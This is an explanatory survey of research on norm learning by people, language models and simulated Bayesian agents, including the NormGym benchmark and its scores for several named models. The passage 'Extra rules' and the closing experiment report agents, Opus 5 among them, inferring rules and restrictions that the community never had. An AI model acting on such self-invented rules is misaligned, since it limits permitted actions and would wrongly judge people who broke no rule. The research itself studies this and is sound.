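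Critics also complained that Dempster's rule requires independent evidence but doesn't define independence. Two baristas who yell because the same boss told them to should not count as two witnesses. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that Bayesian theory at least provides a way to decide whether data are independent. Shafer replied that a Bayesian must first judge whether that method fits the situation.

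### Are priors really unavailable?

Olson and Forbus prefer belief functions to Bayes' rule mainly because they think a hearer has no way to get priors over what other people believe, since we can't observe minds the way we observe dice rolls. But this argument would also rule out estimating whether Mary is sincere, which their theory requires the hearer to do. If a hearer can estimate Mary's honesty by imagining themselves in her place, they can estimate what people are likely to think about shoes in the same way.

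A Bayesian without evidence might spread the prior evenly, but Olson rejects this in the thesis as too strong an assumption. A good reason to agree is that the result depends on how the hearer divides up the question. "Not required" gets a probability of 1/2 if the prior is split evenly between "obligatory" and "not required", but 2/3 if it is split evenly over the three statuses, even though the hearer knows nothing more. A belief function avoids this choice by leaving all of the hearer's belief uncommitted.

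The choice can matter. Suppose an unreliable speaker would have said the same words whatever they believed. For the first visitor, Mary's remark multiplies the odds of "not required" by 1/0.1, or 10, and Demarcus's order multiplies them by 0.7. For the second visitor, the factors are 2 and 0.2. The table shows the resulting probability of "not required".

| Prior for "not required" | First visitor | Second visitor |
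|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| 2/3 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 1/10 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

With either even prior, the visitors still lean in opposite directions. They disagree because they trust the speakers to different degrees, so switching to Bayes' rule would not remove the disagreement.

The last row is for visitors who have good reason to expect a shoe rule, perhaps because nine out of ten similar islands have one. The first visitor would then lean towards "obligatory" too, and leaving out the prior would ignore useful evidence. Belief functions can include the prior, because ordinary probabilities are a special case of them. Combining it with the two statements by Dempster's rule also gives 0.44. A hearer can therefore use a prior when they have one and do without otherwise, which seems the most sensible position.

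The two camps have disagreed more sharply in the past. Shafer recalls the statistician John Pratt writing in 1986 that trying to justify departures from Bayesian decision theory was a waste of time. Shafer himself thought that neither method is binding and that each should be judged by whether it produces persuasive results.

### Later work

The thesis reports the first test of the theory. Olson built the theory into Companion, an AI system that reasons with explicit facts and rules, and taught the system norms about 109 actions from psychologists' questionnaires. Some norms were moral, such as not hitting people, and others were conventions, such as not eating with one's fingers. Companion learned all 109 norms correctly in the "Normal World", but learned that hitting people was obligatory in the "Inverted World", where the testimony reversed every norm.

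This shows that the software works but is a weak test of the theory. Olson set the reliability of every speaker at 0.9, so he didn't test the hypothesis about honesty. One unopposed statement at that level gives an interval of [0.9, 1], and the midpoint of 0.95 passes the threshold without being combined with other evidence.

The experiment is more informative about a hearer's moral background. Olson gave a second version of Companion seven moral axioms, including bans on harm and lying and a duty to help, which took priority over testimony. In the Inverted World, this version resisted 28 of the 34 reversed moral norms and still learned 74 of the 75 reversed conventions. The original version resisted none of the reversed moral norms. So two hearers who trust every speaker equally can adopt opposite norms if only one has moral commitments that testimony can't override.

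All six failures involved duties to help. Unlike a general ban on harm, which applies to every way of harming someone, a general duty to help doesn't imply a duty to help in any particular way. Companion therefore had no basis for rejecting testimony that people shouldn't help someone who is injured.

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) considers a single speaker who changes their mind. Karli first tells an AI agent not to share her medical records, and later allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions. The agent treats the permission as an exception to the ban. If she later repeats the general ban, it cancels the exception. The order of instructions therefore matters, unlike in the theory of group norms. This difference is reasonable because a person's latest instruction should usually replace their earlier ones, while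 the last islander to speak has no special authority over the others.

The agent also needs a default for anything Karli hasn't mentioned. Olson and colleagues suggest treating sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, as forbidden until she permits them, and simple acts, such as sitting down, as permitted until she forbids them. Two agents that both believe everything Karli says could still disagree about acts she hasn't mentioned if their defaults differ.

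## People who start with different assumptions about whom a rule covers

A learner who knows that an action is forbidden still has to work out whom the ban covers. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. Most such limits are mundane. For example, only cashiers may take money from a till. Psychologists call a norm *parochial* if it applies only to certain groups and *inclusive* if it applies to everyone. People rarely say whom a norm covers, so two newcomers who see a community rebuke the same people may reach different conclusions about its scope.

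### Ribbons on an island

In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020) tested how 480 adults decide whom a rule covers. Participants saw an imaginary island with about 100 inhabitants. In three of the four conditions, two groups called Hibbles and Glerks lived there, and about 35% of each group wore ribbons. Participants then watched a video that identified four ribbon-wearers as breaking a rule. All four belonged to the same group, which made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the population, depending on the condition. In the fourth condition, the island had only one group.

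Participants judged whether other ribbon-wearers, including a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg, were also breaking the rule. They then repeated the task with hats. The table shows how often they said "against the rule".

| Sampled group's share of the island | Same group | Outside the group | Visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 87% | 39% | 48% |
| 80% | 92% | 48% | 53% |
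| 100% | 83% | 71% | 72% |

The smaller the group, the more often people confined the rule to it. Among those who stated a rule in their own words, 30% made it inclusive in the 20% condition, compared with 78% in the one-group condition. Ribbons were equally common in every group and every condition, so the popular psychological theory that people automatically treat a group's habits as rules for that group can't explain this pattern.

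### The size principle

Partington and colleagues explain the pattern by the size principle, which favours the narrowest hypothesis that fits all the examples. They illustrate it with a die that has either four sides or ten and rolls 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1. Either die could produce these rolls, but it would be a suspicious coincidence for a ten-sided die never to land above 4. Each roll is 2.5 times as probable with the four-sided die, so the eight rolls favour it by about 1,500 to 1.

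For norms, the "size" of a hypothesis is the number of people who could break the rule if it were true. If examples come at random from those people, the probability of any particular set of *n* examples is (1/size)ⁿ. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds of an inclusive rule after *n* examples = prior odds × (group's share)ⁿ

Four examples from one group lower the odds of an inclusive rule by an amount that depends on the group's share of everyone doing the action, such as wearing a ribbon. The examples divide the odds by 625 if that share is 20%, by 16 if it is 50%, and by 2.4 if it is 80%.

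### Four rebukes in an office

In a hypothetical office, half of the people who wear headphones are interns. Two new employees, Ana and Ben, see the manager rebuke four interns for wearing headphones. The rule could cover everyone or only interns.

At first, Ana thinks a rule for all staff and a rule for interns only are equally likely. The evidence divides the odds of an all-staff rule by 16, so hers fall from 1 to 1/16, a probability of 0.06. Ben has only worked in places where rules applied to all staff, so he starts with odds of 50 to 1. His fall to 50/16, or about 3.1, a probability of 0.76. If neither is an intern, Ana will put her headphones on and Ben will leave his in his bag.

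Further rebukes could resolve the disagreement. If the manager keeps rebuking only interns, Ben will adopt Ana's view at the sixth rebuke, when his odds drop to 50/64. If the manager rebukes anyone else, Ana will have to give up the idea that the rule covers only interns.

But suppose the manager's desk is in the interns' room. The manager would then catch only interns even if the rule also covered other employees, so the four rebukes would not help to determine its scope. An employee who knew where the desk was would keep their initial odds, however many interns they saw rebuked.

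Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, call the two assumptions strong and weak sampling. Under strong sampling, examples come from the set that the true rule covers, so the size principle applies. Under weak sampling, examples can rule hypotheses out but can't favour a narrow one over a broad one that also fits. Navarro and colleagues let a learner be anywhere in between, by treating each example as strongly sampled with probability θ:

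P(example | hypothesis) = (1 − θ) / (number of possible examples) + θ / (number the hypothesis covers)

Two experiments on simpler generalisation tasks estimated θ separately for each participant. Most participants mixed the two assumptions, but in widely different proportions. Two people with the same prior could therefore see the same four rebukes and reach different conclusions about whom the rule covers.

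### Do people expect rules to cover everyone?

In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) compared the adults' answers with those of a Bayesian learner with an even prior and strong sampling. The learner would have chosen an inclusive rule less than 1% of the time in the 20% condition, 6% in the 50% condition and 29% in the 80% condition. The adults chose one 28%, 39% and 48% of the time. Partington and colleagues conclude that people have a prior bias towards inclusive rules.

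However, no single prior fits these figures. If each percentage were one learner's posterior, that learner would need prior odds of about 243 to 1 in the 20% condition, 10 to 1 in the 50% condition and 2 to 1 in the 80% condition. Participants were assigned to these conditions at random, so their priors should have been similar in each.

Weaker sampling assumptions fit the adults' answers better than large differences in their priors do. If priors varied and each person picked whichever rule they found more probable, 28% of adults would need prior odds above 625 to 1, which is hard to believe for a rule about ribbons on an imaginary island. With weaker sampling assumptions, an even prior and a θ of 0.08, the predictions are 25%, 42% and 48%, close to the real answers without any bias towards inclusive rules. The fit is worse in the one-group condition, where the prediction is 50% and the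 adults gave 70%, but those adults had seen only one group, so a narrow rule may not have occurred to them.

Some participants may also have thought that ribbons were a privilege of the majority, a possibility the model leaves out. In the 20% condition, people applied the rule to the visitor more often than to the island's majority, which is hard to explain if the only options are a ban for the minority and a ban for everyone. A majority privilege would explain it, since a visitor would not have that privilege either.

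The 2023 paper also tested 120 children aged 5 to 8. In the 20% condition, 5- and 6-year-olds extended the rule beyond the sampled group in 66% of their judgments, compared with 38% for 7- and 8-year-olds and 28% for adults. The youngest children's judgments were about equally inclusive whether the rule-breakers came from a small group or a large one. A 6-year-old and an adult who watched the same video would therefore often infer different rules. The children's data are noisier, though. In 22% of trials, they didn't apply the rule even to another member of the sampled group.

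### The same punishments with different starting beliefs

Partington and colleagues inferred people's starting beliefs from their answers, whereas Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, set those beliefs themselves. In their model, an observer assumes that an authority weighs what it would gain or lose by punishing, the harm to the offender, and whether the punishment fits the offence. A harsh punishment could mean that the act was seriously wrong or that the authority is unfair. Observers update both beliefs at once, so what they already think of the authority affects what they learn about the act, and vice versa.

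In one experiment, 165 people read about an authority who harshly punished someone for "daxing" on each of four consecutive days. Some had first read that daxing was harmful, and others that it was harmless. A third group knew nothing about daxing but had read that the authority cared about justice.

After the four punishments, the "harmful" group and the group that trusted the authority differed by only 0.05 points on a seven-point scale of how wrong daxing was. The "harmful" and "harmless" groups still differed by 2 points. Their ratings of the authority's concern for justice also differed by 1.7 points, although neither group had known anything about its motives at the start. The model predicted both the agreement and the split.

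This is better evidence that background beliefs change what people learn from sanctions, because the researchers controlled those beliefs. It is about how wrong an act is, not whom a rule covers, but the same reasoning could apply to scope. If Ana thought the manager disliked interns, she could explain the four rebukes without any rule about headphones.

### Trays and litter

Tan and Ong assume that a norm covers everyone in a setting, so the observer only has to infer whether the norm exists. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, which shares an author with their study, later gave simulated agents the same assumption.

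Tan and Ong tested the model on 200 people in the United States with two stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who has been watching, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up. Some participants estimated how likely the norm and the characters' desires were at the outset. Others estimated how the characters would act if they had certain desires or if the norm existed. Tan and Ong averaged these estimates, combined them using Bayes' rule, and compared the results with the judgments of another group, who were told what the characters did.

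They tried three accounts of how people think norms work, plus two simplified models, one without norms and one without desires. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgments.

| Model | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect actions directly and also change desires | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
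| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the first model, partly because participants' direct estimates supported it. Participants thought a norm would change what the characters wanted, and would also affect their actions even if their desires stayed the same. The first model also predicted judgments about litter best, but for trays it was the worst of the three main models and no better than the model without norms. The high correlations therefore show that Bayesian models can predict average judgments well, but they are weak evidence for the first model in particular.

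### What averages can hide

Tan and Ong suspect that differences between participants' internal models made the results for trays less clear. They couldn't check this for individual participants because, within each story, different people gave the priors and the posteriors. An average may not match any individual's view. In the office example, Ana gives an inclusive rule a probability of 0.06 and Ben gives it 0.76. Their average is 0.41, the probability that a single employee with prior odds of 11 to 1 would give. A researcher who had only the average might report that employees were mildly biased towards inclusive rules and unsure about this one, even though Ana has no such bias and both have fairly clear opinions.

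*Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* raises a similar objection to a well-known 2006 result, in which people's predictions about everyday quantities, such as how long a cake takes to bake, looked like ideal Bayesian inference. Those predictions were averages over many people. The paper conjectures that the accuracy came mainly from the averaging, and that individuals may use simple rules of thumb.

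*Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (2024) estimated how each participant responded to other people's choices, which can reveal minorities that an average would hide. When choosing between paintings, most people tended to follow the majority, but a minority did the opposite. Most participants also expected the option they preferred to be more popular. If people do the same with norms, those who like quiet libraries will start with a higher prior for a ban on talking.

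*A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 32 people each, in which participants watched groups of cartoon characters move in straight lines or jump. Each participant estimated the probability of a norm before and after watching, and how probable the movements would be with and without one. The researchers applied Bayes' rule to each person's own estimates, and the results predicted that person's conclusions.

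In the third experiment, the best model treated inferences about norms as independent of inferences about desires, unlike Tan and Ong's preferred model. Duan and colleagues suggest that this is because their norms were new to participants, whereas people may have internalised a norm against littering. Participants also agreed fairly closely. When all the characters they watched moved in straight lines, they gave the norm an average probability of 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Their initial estimates had averaged close to 0.5, so background knowledge may divide people less when a norm is unfamiliar. However, the researchers chose one best model for the whole sample, which could hide a few people who reasoned differently.

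To find out why people disagree about scope, researchers would need to follow each person as the evidence accumulates. Suppose Ben has a colleague, Dev, who starts with odds of only 3 to 1 for an inclusive rule but believes the manager never sees anyone except interns. After four rebukes of interns, Dev gives an inclusive rule a probability of 0.75 and Ben gives it 0.76, so researchers who questioned them only at that point would find them almost identical. After four more, Ben would be down to 0.16 and Dev would still be at 0.75.

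## Language models learning the same hidden norm

Language models are easier to follow step by step than people, because a model can write down its current belief after every observation. Li and colleagues used this in NormGym, a simulated community where a language model arrives as a newcomer and has 200 steps to infer a hidden norm. Seven models each tried to learn 50 norms, which produced 70,000 statements of belief. The models got the same kinds of information but often learned different norms.

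NormGym tests normative competence, which is an agent's ability to notice social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust what it does. Gillian Hadfield, one of the paper's authors, developed the concept. She also co-wrote *Reading the Room*, which argues that AI systems need this ability because norms are too numerous and change too quickly for developers to train them all in. A developer can train a model to follow principles, but those principles won't include the conventions of an office that the model joins next year.

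### Fifty arbitrary norms

NormGym is a grid world with ten layouts, including a café, a bank and a library. Between six and ten agents move around it on errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Each agent has an orange, green or blue shirt that shows its social group. The norms belong to four families:

| Family | Norms | What the norms regulate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where agents may go | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
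| Procedure | 11 | How or when an agent may act | Nobody may move on turns divisible by three |
| Coordination | 16 | How agents queue | The queue starts one step to the left, then runs straight back from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Who gets a shared resource | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom and blue by the right |

Li and colleagues made the norms arbitrary so that a model couldn't reproduce them from its training. A model can't predict in advance which way the queue bends in this café, but it can still predict that a café will have a queue, so arbitrary norms reduce the influence of background knowledge without removing it. *NormAct* (2026) tests the opposite case, in which a simulated agent has to apply a familiar norm that nobody has stated, such as using a crosswalk.

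Many real norms are partly arbitrary too. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, count a shared pattern of behaviour as a norm only if similar communities could have settled on a different one. They cite a survey of how landowners and labourers divide the harvest in over 300 Indian villages. Almost everyone in a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages, even those with similar soil and rainfall. A labourer who moved to another village would have had to learn the local terms.

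Their definition also requires members of a community to maintain a norm by rewarding or punishing each other. NormGym's residents don't do this. A planning program controls them, and the software applies the sanctions. NormGym can therefore show whether a newcomer learns a rule from sanctions, but not whether it would help to enforce one. NormGym also can't show how much a model would respond to disapproval alone, because the instructions specify a 20-point penalty for each violation. Anagnou and Salge criticise experiments with such built-in stakes for this reason.

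### Learning, then a test

At each step, the newcomer receives an image of the scene and a text that lists the agents' positions. The newcomer then moves one square or waits, and states its current belief about the norm and its confidence in that belief. Agents can break the norm, but a red cross then marks the offender for one step. At least one resident ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe violations.

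The evidence is unusually clear because every violation draws a cross. Suppose an observer knows that the norm bans movement on every third turn, but not whether the ban starts on turn 1, 2 or 3. If residents moved on turns 4 and 5 without getting a cross, the ban would have to start on turn 3, and the observer would have learned the norm in two turns without seeing a sanction. The newcomer's task is much harder because it has no list of candidates, and its hypothesis space contains any rule that it can think of and put into words.

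After 200 steps in the café, Li and colleagues freeze the newcomer's belief and run six tests, three in the café and three in a layout the newcomer hasn't seen. In each test, the shortest route breaks the norm. The main measure is joint success, which requires the newcomer to complete both of its errands without a violation.

Counting violations alone would reward a newcomer for standing still. Li and colleagues saw roughly this result when they trained conventional reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error, for a million steps on each norm. With penalties for violations and collisions, these learners waited on about 55% of steps in the café tests. Their joint success was 8.0% or 12.7%, depending on the type of network.

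The table gives joint success in the café tests, in per cent.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best human on each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

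Four smaller models scored between 0% and 3.3%. Opus 5 scored 51.3% in unfamiliar layouts, almost as high as its score in the café, so most of what it learned wasn't specific to the café. Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm. Li and colleagues don't report the same check for Opus 5 or Gemini. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since these tests, so the scores don't represent the best that models can do now.

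The human figure in the table counts only the best person's result on each norm, not the average. Fifty people attempted two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. If each person had an independent 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed about 88% of the time. The figure shows that people can solve the tasks, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to check, but a typical person may not do better than Opus 5.

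### Same community, different norms

Opus 5 scored somewhat higher than Sol overall, but the two models succeeded on different norms. Opus 5 passed 32 of the 48 café tests on queueing and Sol passed 10, although Sol passed 44 when it knew the norm. On allocation, Sol passed 16 of the 33 tests and Opus 5 passed 10. Gemini scored well below Sol overall but higher than Sol on queueing.

The difference on queueing is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference on allocation is less certain. All three café tests for a norm use the same learned belief, so each model made only 11 separate attempts to learn an allocation norm.

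Opus 5 passed 17 more of the 150 café tests than Sol. Each model scored higher in some families of tests, so their results must have differed on at least 29 tests. In some of these, both models may have learned the norm and one may have followed it incorrectly. But Sol scored high when it knew the norm, which suggests that many of the differences came from what the models had learned. For example, Opus 5 might join the back of a bent queue in a café where Sol would walk straight to the counter.

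Such differences could come from any of the four ways in which learners can differ. The models may have considered different rules, started with different views of which rules were plausible, or interpreted the same events differently. They all received images, but some may have read them better than others, just as two robots with identical cameras can differ in how well they recognise a room.

Their observations also differed, because each newcomer chose its own route and received its own penalties, and the residents moved around it. Opus 5 and Sol may therefore have seen quite different things by step 200, even under the same norm. Each model had only one learning period per norm, so it isn't clear how much two runs of the same model would have differed.

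Researchers could show every model the same recordings and ask for its belief at the same points, so that any disagreement would come from the models rather than their routes. Running each model on the same recording several times would show how much its answers vary.

### Learning from one's own penalties

The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps but improved little after that, even though the newcomers kept breaking norms. Li and colleagues measured this by having Sol rate, from 1 to 7, how well each stated belief matched the true norm. Sol rated its own beliefs as well as those of the other models, but 30 people who checked a sample of the ratings agreed or strongly agreed with 70% of them.

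A newcomer's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent's violations, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, Sol believed from step 40 to step 96 that agents must not move within a distance of 6 of anyone from another group, though other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty during that time. Sol gave up the belief only when it received a penalty itself.

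A single unpunished move should have refuted this belief, since every violation in NormGym draws a sanction. Sol may not have known that, but even if the community punished only 5% of violations, the probability of 173 unpunished ones in a row would be 0.95¹⁷³, or about 1 in 7,000. The prompt may have made the mistaken rule seem more plausible, because it includes an instruction for newcomers to consider how an agent's group affects collisions, although group has no effect on them.

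The asymmetry is probably real, but the design of the test may exaggerate it. The prompt describes a newcomer's own penalties in words, while other agents' penalties appear only as crosses in the image. The newcomer's memory covers its last ten steps and up to five earlier steps on which it received penalties. It contains no separate record of other agents' penalties, so these are lost unless the model mentioned them in its reasoning. A fairer comparison would report and store both kinds of penalty the same way.

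Timing could also widen the gap. A newcomer is more likely to break a norm when its belief about the norm is wrong, which is also when the belief can improve most. Other agents' violations happen whether or not the newcomer's belief is wrong, so they should improve it less on average, even if the newcomer gives them the same weight as its own.

Compliance is so common that each instance should change a good learner's belief only slightly. These small changes should add up, but Sol's didn't in the 173-move example. Memory limits are a weak explanation, because there were only about three such moves per step. Bayesian learners in a similar grid world, by contrast, update their beliefs on every move they watch. Most people who played NormGym said they relied on watching others, either exclusively or in combination with their own penalties.

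What a newcomer learns from its own penalties depends on where it goes. Suppose two copies of a model enter a community that bans the bottom door. One copy heads for that door and gets a penalty, while the other always leaves by the left door. Only the first is likely to learn the ban, even if both see the same residents avoiding the bottom door.

### Extra rules

Opus 5 had the highest score but not the most accurate beliefs. It often finished with four or more rules, although each community had only one norm. Of the rules it stated, 43% were additions that the norm neither contained nor implied, and another 29% just repeated its instructions, such as to avoid collisions. Sol stated fewer rules, and 34% of them were correct or partly correct. (Sol was again the judge.)

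In one café, Opus 5 correctly inferred that the queue bends left, but it also inferred that agents had to leave by a certain route and keep out of several areas. These extra rules did little harm because a newcomer that avoids permitted squares can still complete its errands without a violation, though it may have to take a detour.

They would matter more if Opus 5 had to judge other agents. It would think a resident who crossed one of those areas had broken a rule, while the rest of the community would see nothing wrong. The newcomer never has to judge or sanction anyone in NormGym, so joint success does not measure this kind of norm conflict.

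### Copying habits along with norms

Extra rules can also come from habits that residents happen to share. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which Sol had a perfect score and gave all the residents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. Sol still had a perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, both bans on using a particular door. In one of these runs, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way.

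*Reading the Room* found much more copying in a different setting. A newcomer joins two other language models in debating difficult exam questions. The other two share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden norm, and otherwise answer "No response." From this sanction, the newcomer can tell that something is wrong but not what it is. The 48 norms include using a musical-note symbol, starting with the invented word "zorbax", and replacing "and" with "drendal".

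The newcomer did not learn these norms just by remembering up to ten past debates, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. The researchers then added a "normative module", a separate component that edits the newcomer's messages to fit the community. They tried four designs, each with several language models, and the choice of model made a large difference. Modules that used Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 69% of the time on average, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 Nano.

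Small changes to a norm could matter just as much. With one design, Qwen3 8B began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when that was the norm. Both words are invented and go in the same position, so background knowledge of norms can't explain the difference. The paper suggests the difference may depend on how the model breaks words into pieces or on the particular examples it saw.

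The design with the highest average, 61%, edited each message to resemble the other agents' messages, without stating a rule. A newcomer can therefore follow a norm fairly well without an explicit belief about it, but if it disagrees with another newcomer, it has no such belief to compare with the other's.

The researchers next gave individual agents harmless habits that the community didn't enforce. The modules that followed norms best also tended to copy the most habits. In one community, a module correctly identified the norm of including a lightning bolt, but decided that messages also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another, where the norm was to include a star, a different module concluded that the norm was to say "velmish".

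Copying a harmless habit can be sensible for a newcomer that isn't sure what the community requires. Children also copy such habits, but less when copying has a clear downside. To test whether the models would also copy less, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy on the exam questions and norm-following fell by more than half. The paper concludes that the modules kept copying the habits and ran out of room for the answer and the norm.

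These results don't necessarily contradict Sol's. Most of the models in the debates were smaller, and "No response" is harder to interpret than a red cross on the offender. Li and colleagues also tested habits only on norms that Sol had already learned perfectly, where it was least likely to be confused. Even so, two newcomers could learn different norms from the same community if only one of them separated the norm from the habits.

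### Training a model to learn norms

Li and colleagues also tried to train this ability into a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They used 33 of the norms for training and kept 17 for testing. The model learned each family separately, so it met only new variants of a kind of norm it had practised. The researchers rewarded it for correct answers on four training tasks:

| Training task | Accuracy on the task, before and after | Joint success on new norms |
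|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a compliant action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The best result was 7 successes in 51 tests (13.7%). The model trained only on judgement had no successes, although it became fairly good at recognising other agents' violations. The comparison is not quite fair to judgement-only training, because the model had practised on successful runs by other language models before the other three kinds of training but not before this one.

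After all four kinds of training, the model's beliefs still barely changed when it watched other agents. This may be partly because the training examples included a written history of everyone's positions and the sanctions observed so far, so the model could learn to use other agents' penalties without learning to notice and remember them. In the live test, it had to spot each cross in the image and mention it in its reasoning to remember the penalty at the next step.

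## Simulated agents that assume everyone shares one set of norms

It is easier to trace a mistaken belief about a norm to its cause in simulated agents whose beliefs follow from a formula than in language models, which don't show how much weight they give to each observation. Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan built such agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, and had each one assume that everyone around it follows the same norms. With this assumption, a novice learned most of a community's norms in 300 steps, and groups that started with no norms came to agree on some. But the agents also believed in many rules that nobody was following.

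### Apples, a river and a cost for breaking norms

A Markov game is a mathematical model of several agents acting in the same environment. At each step, every agent chooses an action and receives its own reward. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state of the environment and the agents' combined actions.

In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's game, agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster near other apples, so stripping an orchard ruins it. They grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Cleaning the river benefits everyone but takes time that could be spent picking apples. Each agent has its own territory, and its appearance shows whether its role is cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian".

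A norm-augmented Markov game is a Markov game with norms, which are tests that classify an agent's history of states and actions as compliant or not. Prohibitions rule out actions that have a certain effect, such as stepping onto a square with an apple in someone else's territory. Obligations have a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

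Each agent has a prior for every candidate norm, which is the probability it gives to the whole population complying with that norm nearly all the time. It also has a built-in aversion to breaking norms:

reward with norms = ordinary reward − sum of (belief in each broken norm × cost of breaking it)

The penalty for breaking a prohibition is 1, the same as the value of an apple. An agent that is 40% sure of a ban on taking a particular apple would therefore value that apple at 0.6. Weighing every possible combination of norms this way would take too much computation, so the agents use one of two shortcuts. With thresholding, an agent obeys every norm it considers at least 95% likely and ignores the rest. With sampling, it draws a random set of norms, with more probable norms more likely to be included, obeys that set for 10 or 15 steps, and then draws again.

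The agents in these experiments don't punish each other. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that motivation matters less for machines than for people, because designers can often build in the motivation to comply. But the machines still have to learn what the norms are. The results therefore apply only to agents with a built-in cost for violating norms, since an agent without one could learn every norm perfectly and still violate them.

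### A separate belief for each norm

An agent learns by considering how probable the others' actions would be if a candidate norm were in force. It assumes that the others plan ahead, want apples, dislike breaking norms, and already know for certain what the norms are. The update for a norm ν is:

new belief in ν ∝ P(others' actions | ν is the only norm) × old belief in ν

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent does the same sum for the case without the norm, then rescales the two results so that they add up to 1. The probabilities of actions come from their value to the agent taking them, Q:

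P(action | ν) ∝ exp(Q)

An agent is therefore more likely to choose an action the more valuable it is, but never certain to.

In a simplified example, an agent passes an apple in someone else's territory and can take it or walk on. Without a ban, taking the apple is worth 1 and walking on is worth 0, so the agent takes it with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. With a ban, the violation subtracts 1, so both options are worth 0 and the probability is 0.5. An observer multiplies its odds of a ban by 0.50/0.27, about 1.86, for each agent that walks on, and by 0.50/0.73, about 0.68, for each agent that takes the apple. Novices in the experiments gave every norm a prior of 0.05. Starting from that prior, a novice's belief in the ban would rise above 0.95 after ten agents in a row walked on.

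Because the observer assumes that all agents follow the same norms, these ten observations can be of ten different agents or of the same agent ten times. This saves time, since an observer that kept a separate belief about each of three agents would need ten such observations of each.

The experiments used 68 candidate norms, which can form 2⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁰, different sets. No agent could score every set, so each agent scored each norm separately, as though no other norm existed. This mean-field approximation leaves out "explaining away", in which support for one explanation reduces the need for another.

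Suppose an observer sees agents pass up many apples, all of which are in other agents' territory and have few apples around them. The agents could be following a ban on taking other agents' apples, a ban on picking where apples are sparse, or both. Suppose each of these possibilities makes the behaviour 1,000 times as probable as it would be with no ban. An observer that considers the two bans jointly would be 99% sure that at least one is in force, but would give each a probability of only 0.51. An observer that updates its belief in each ban separately would give each a probability of 0.98 and obey both.

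### A novice among three experienced agents

In the first experiment, a novice joined three experienced agents, one in each role. The experienced agents were certain of five norms, including bans on taking apples, a duty for cleaners to clean the river, and a duty for farmers to pay the cleaner in apples. Every condition in the study had 13 runs.

The novice learned most of the norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with earlier agents that needed millions of steps to learn by trial and error. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because its novice started with a list of candidate norms that included the right ones and a reasonably accurate model of how the environment works.

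Recall is the share of the community's norms that the novice accepted, and precision is the share of its accepted norms that were in force. The first two columns of results below come from the paper, and the last two are estimates based on them.

| Steps | Recall | Precision | Norms in force that it accepted | Other norms that it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
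| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

By the end, the novice had found about four of the five norms, but it also believed in about nine that the community did not have. More observation made its list more complete but less accurate. It also added roughly nine to twelve extra norms when the community had only one to four.

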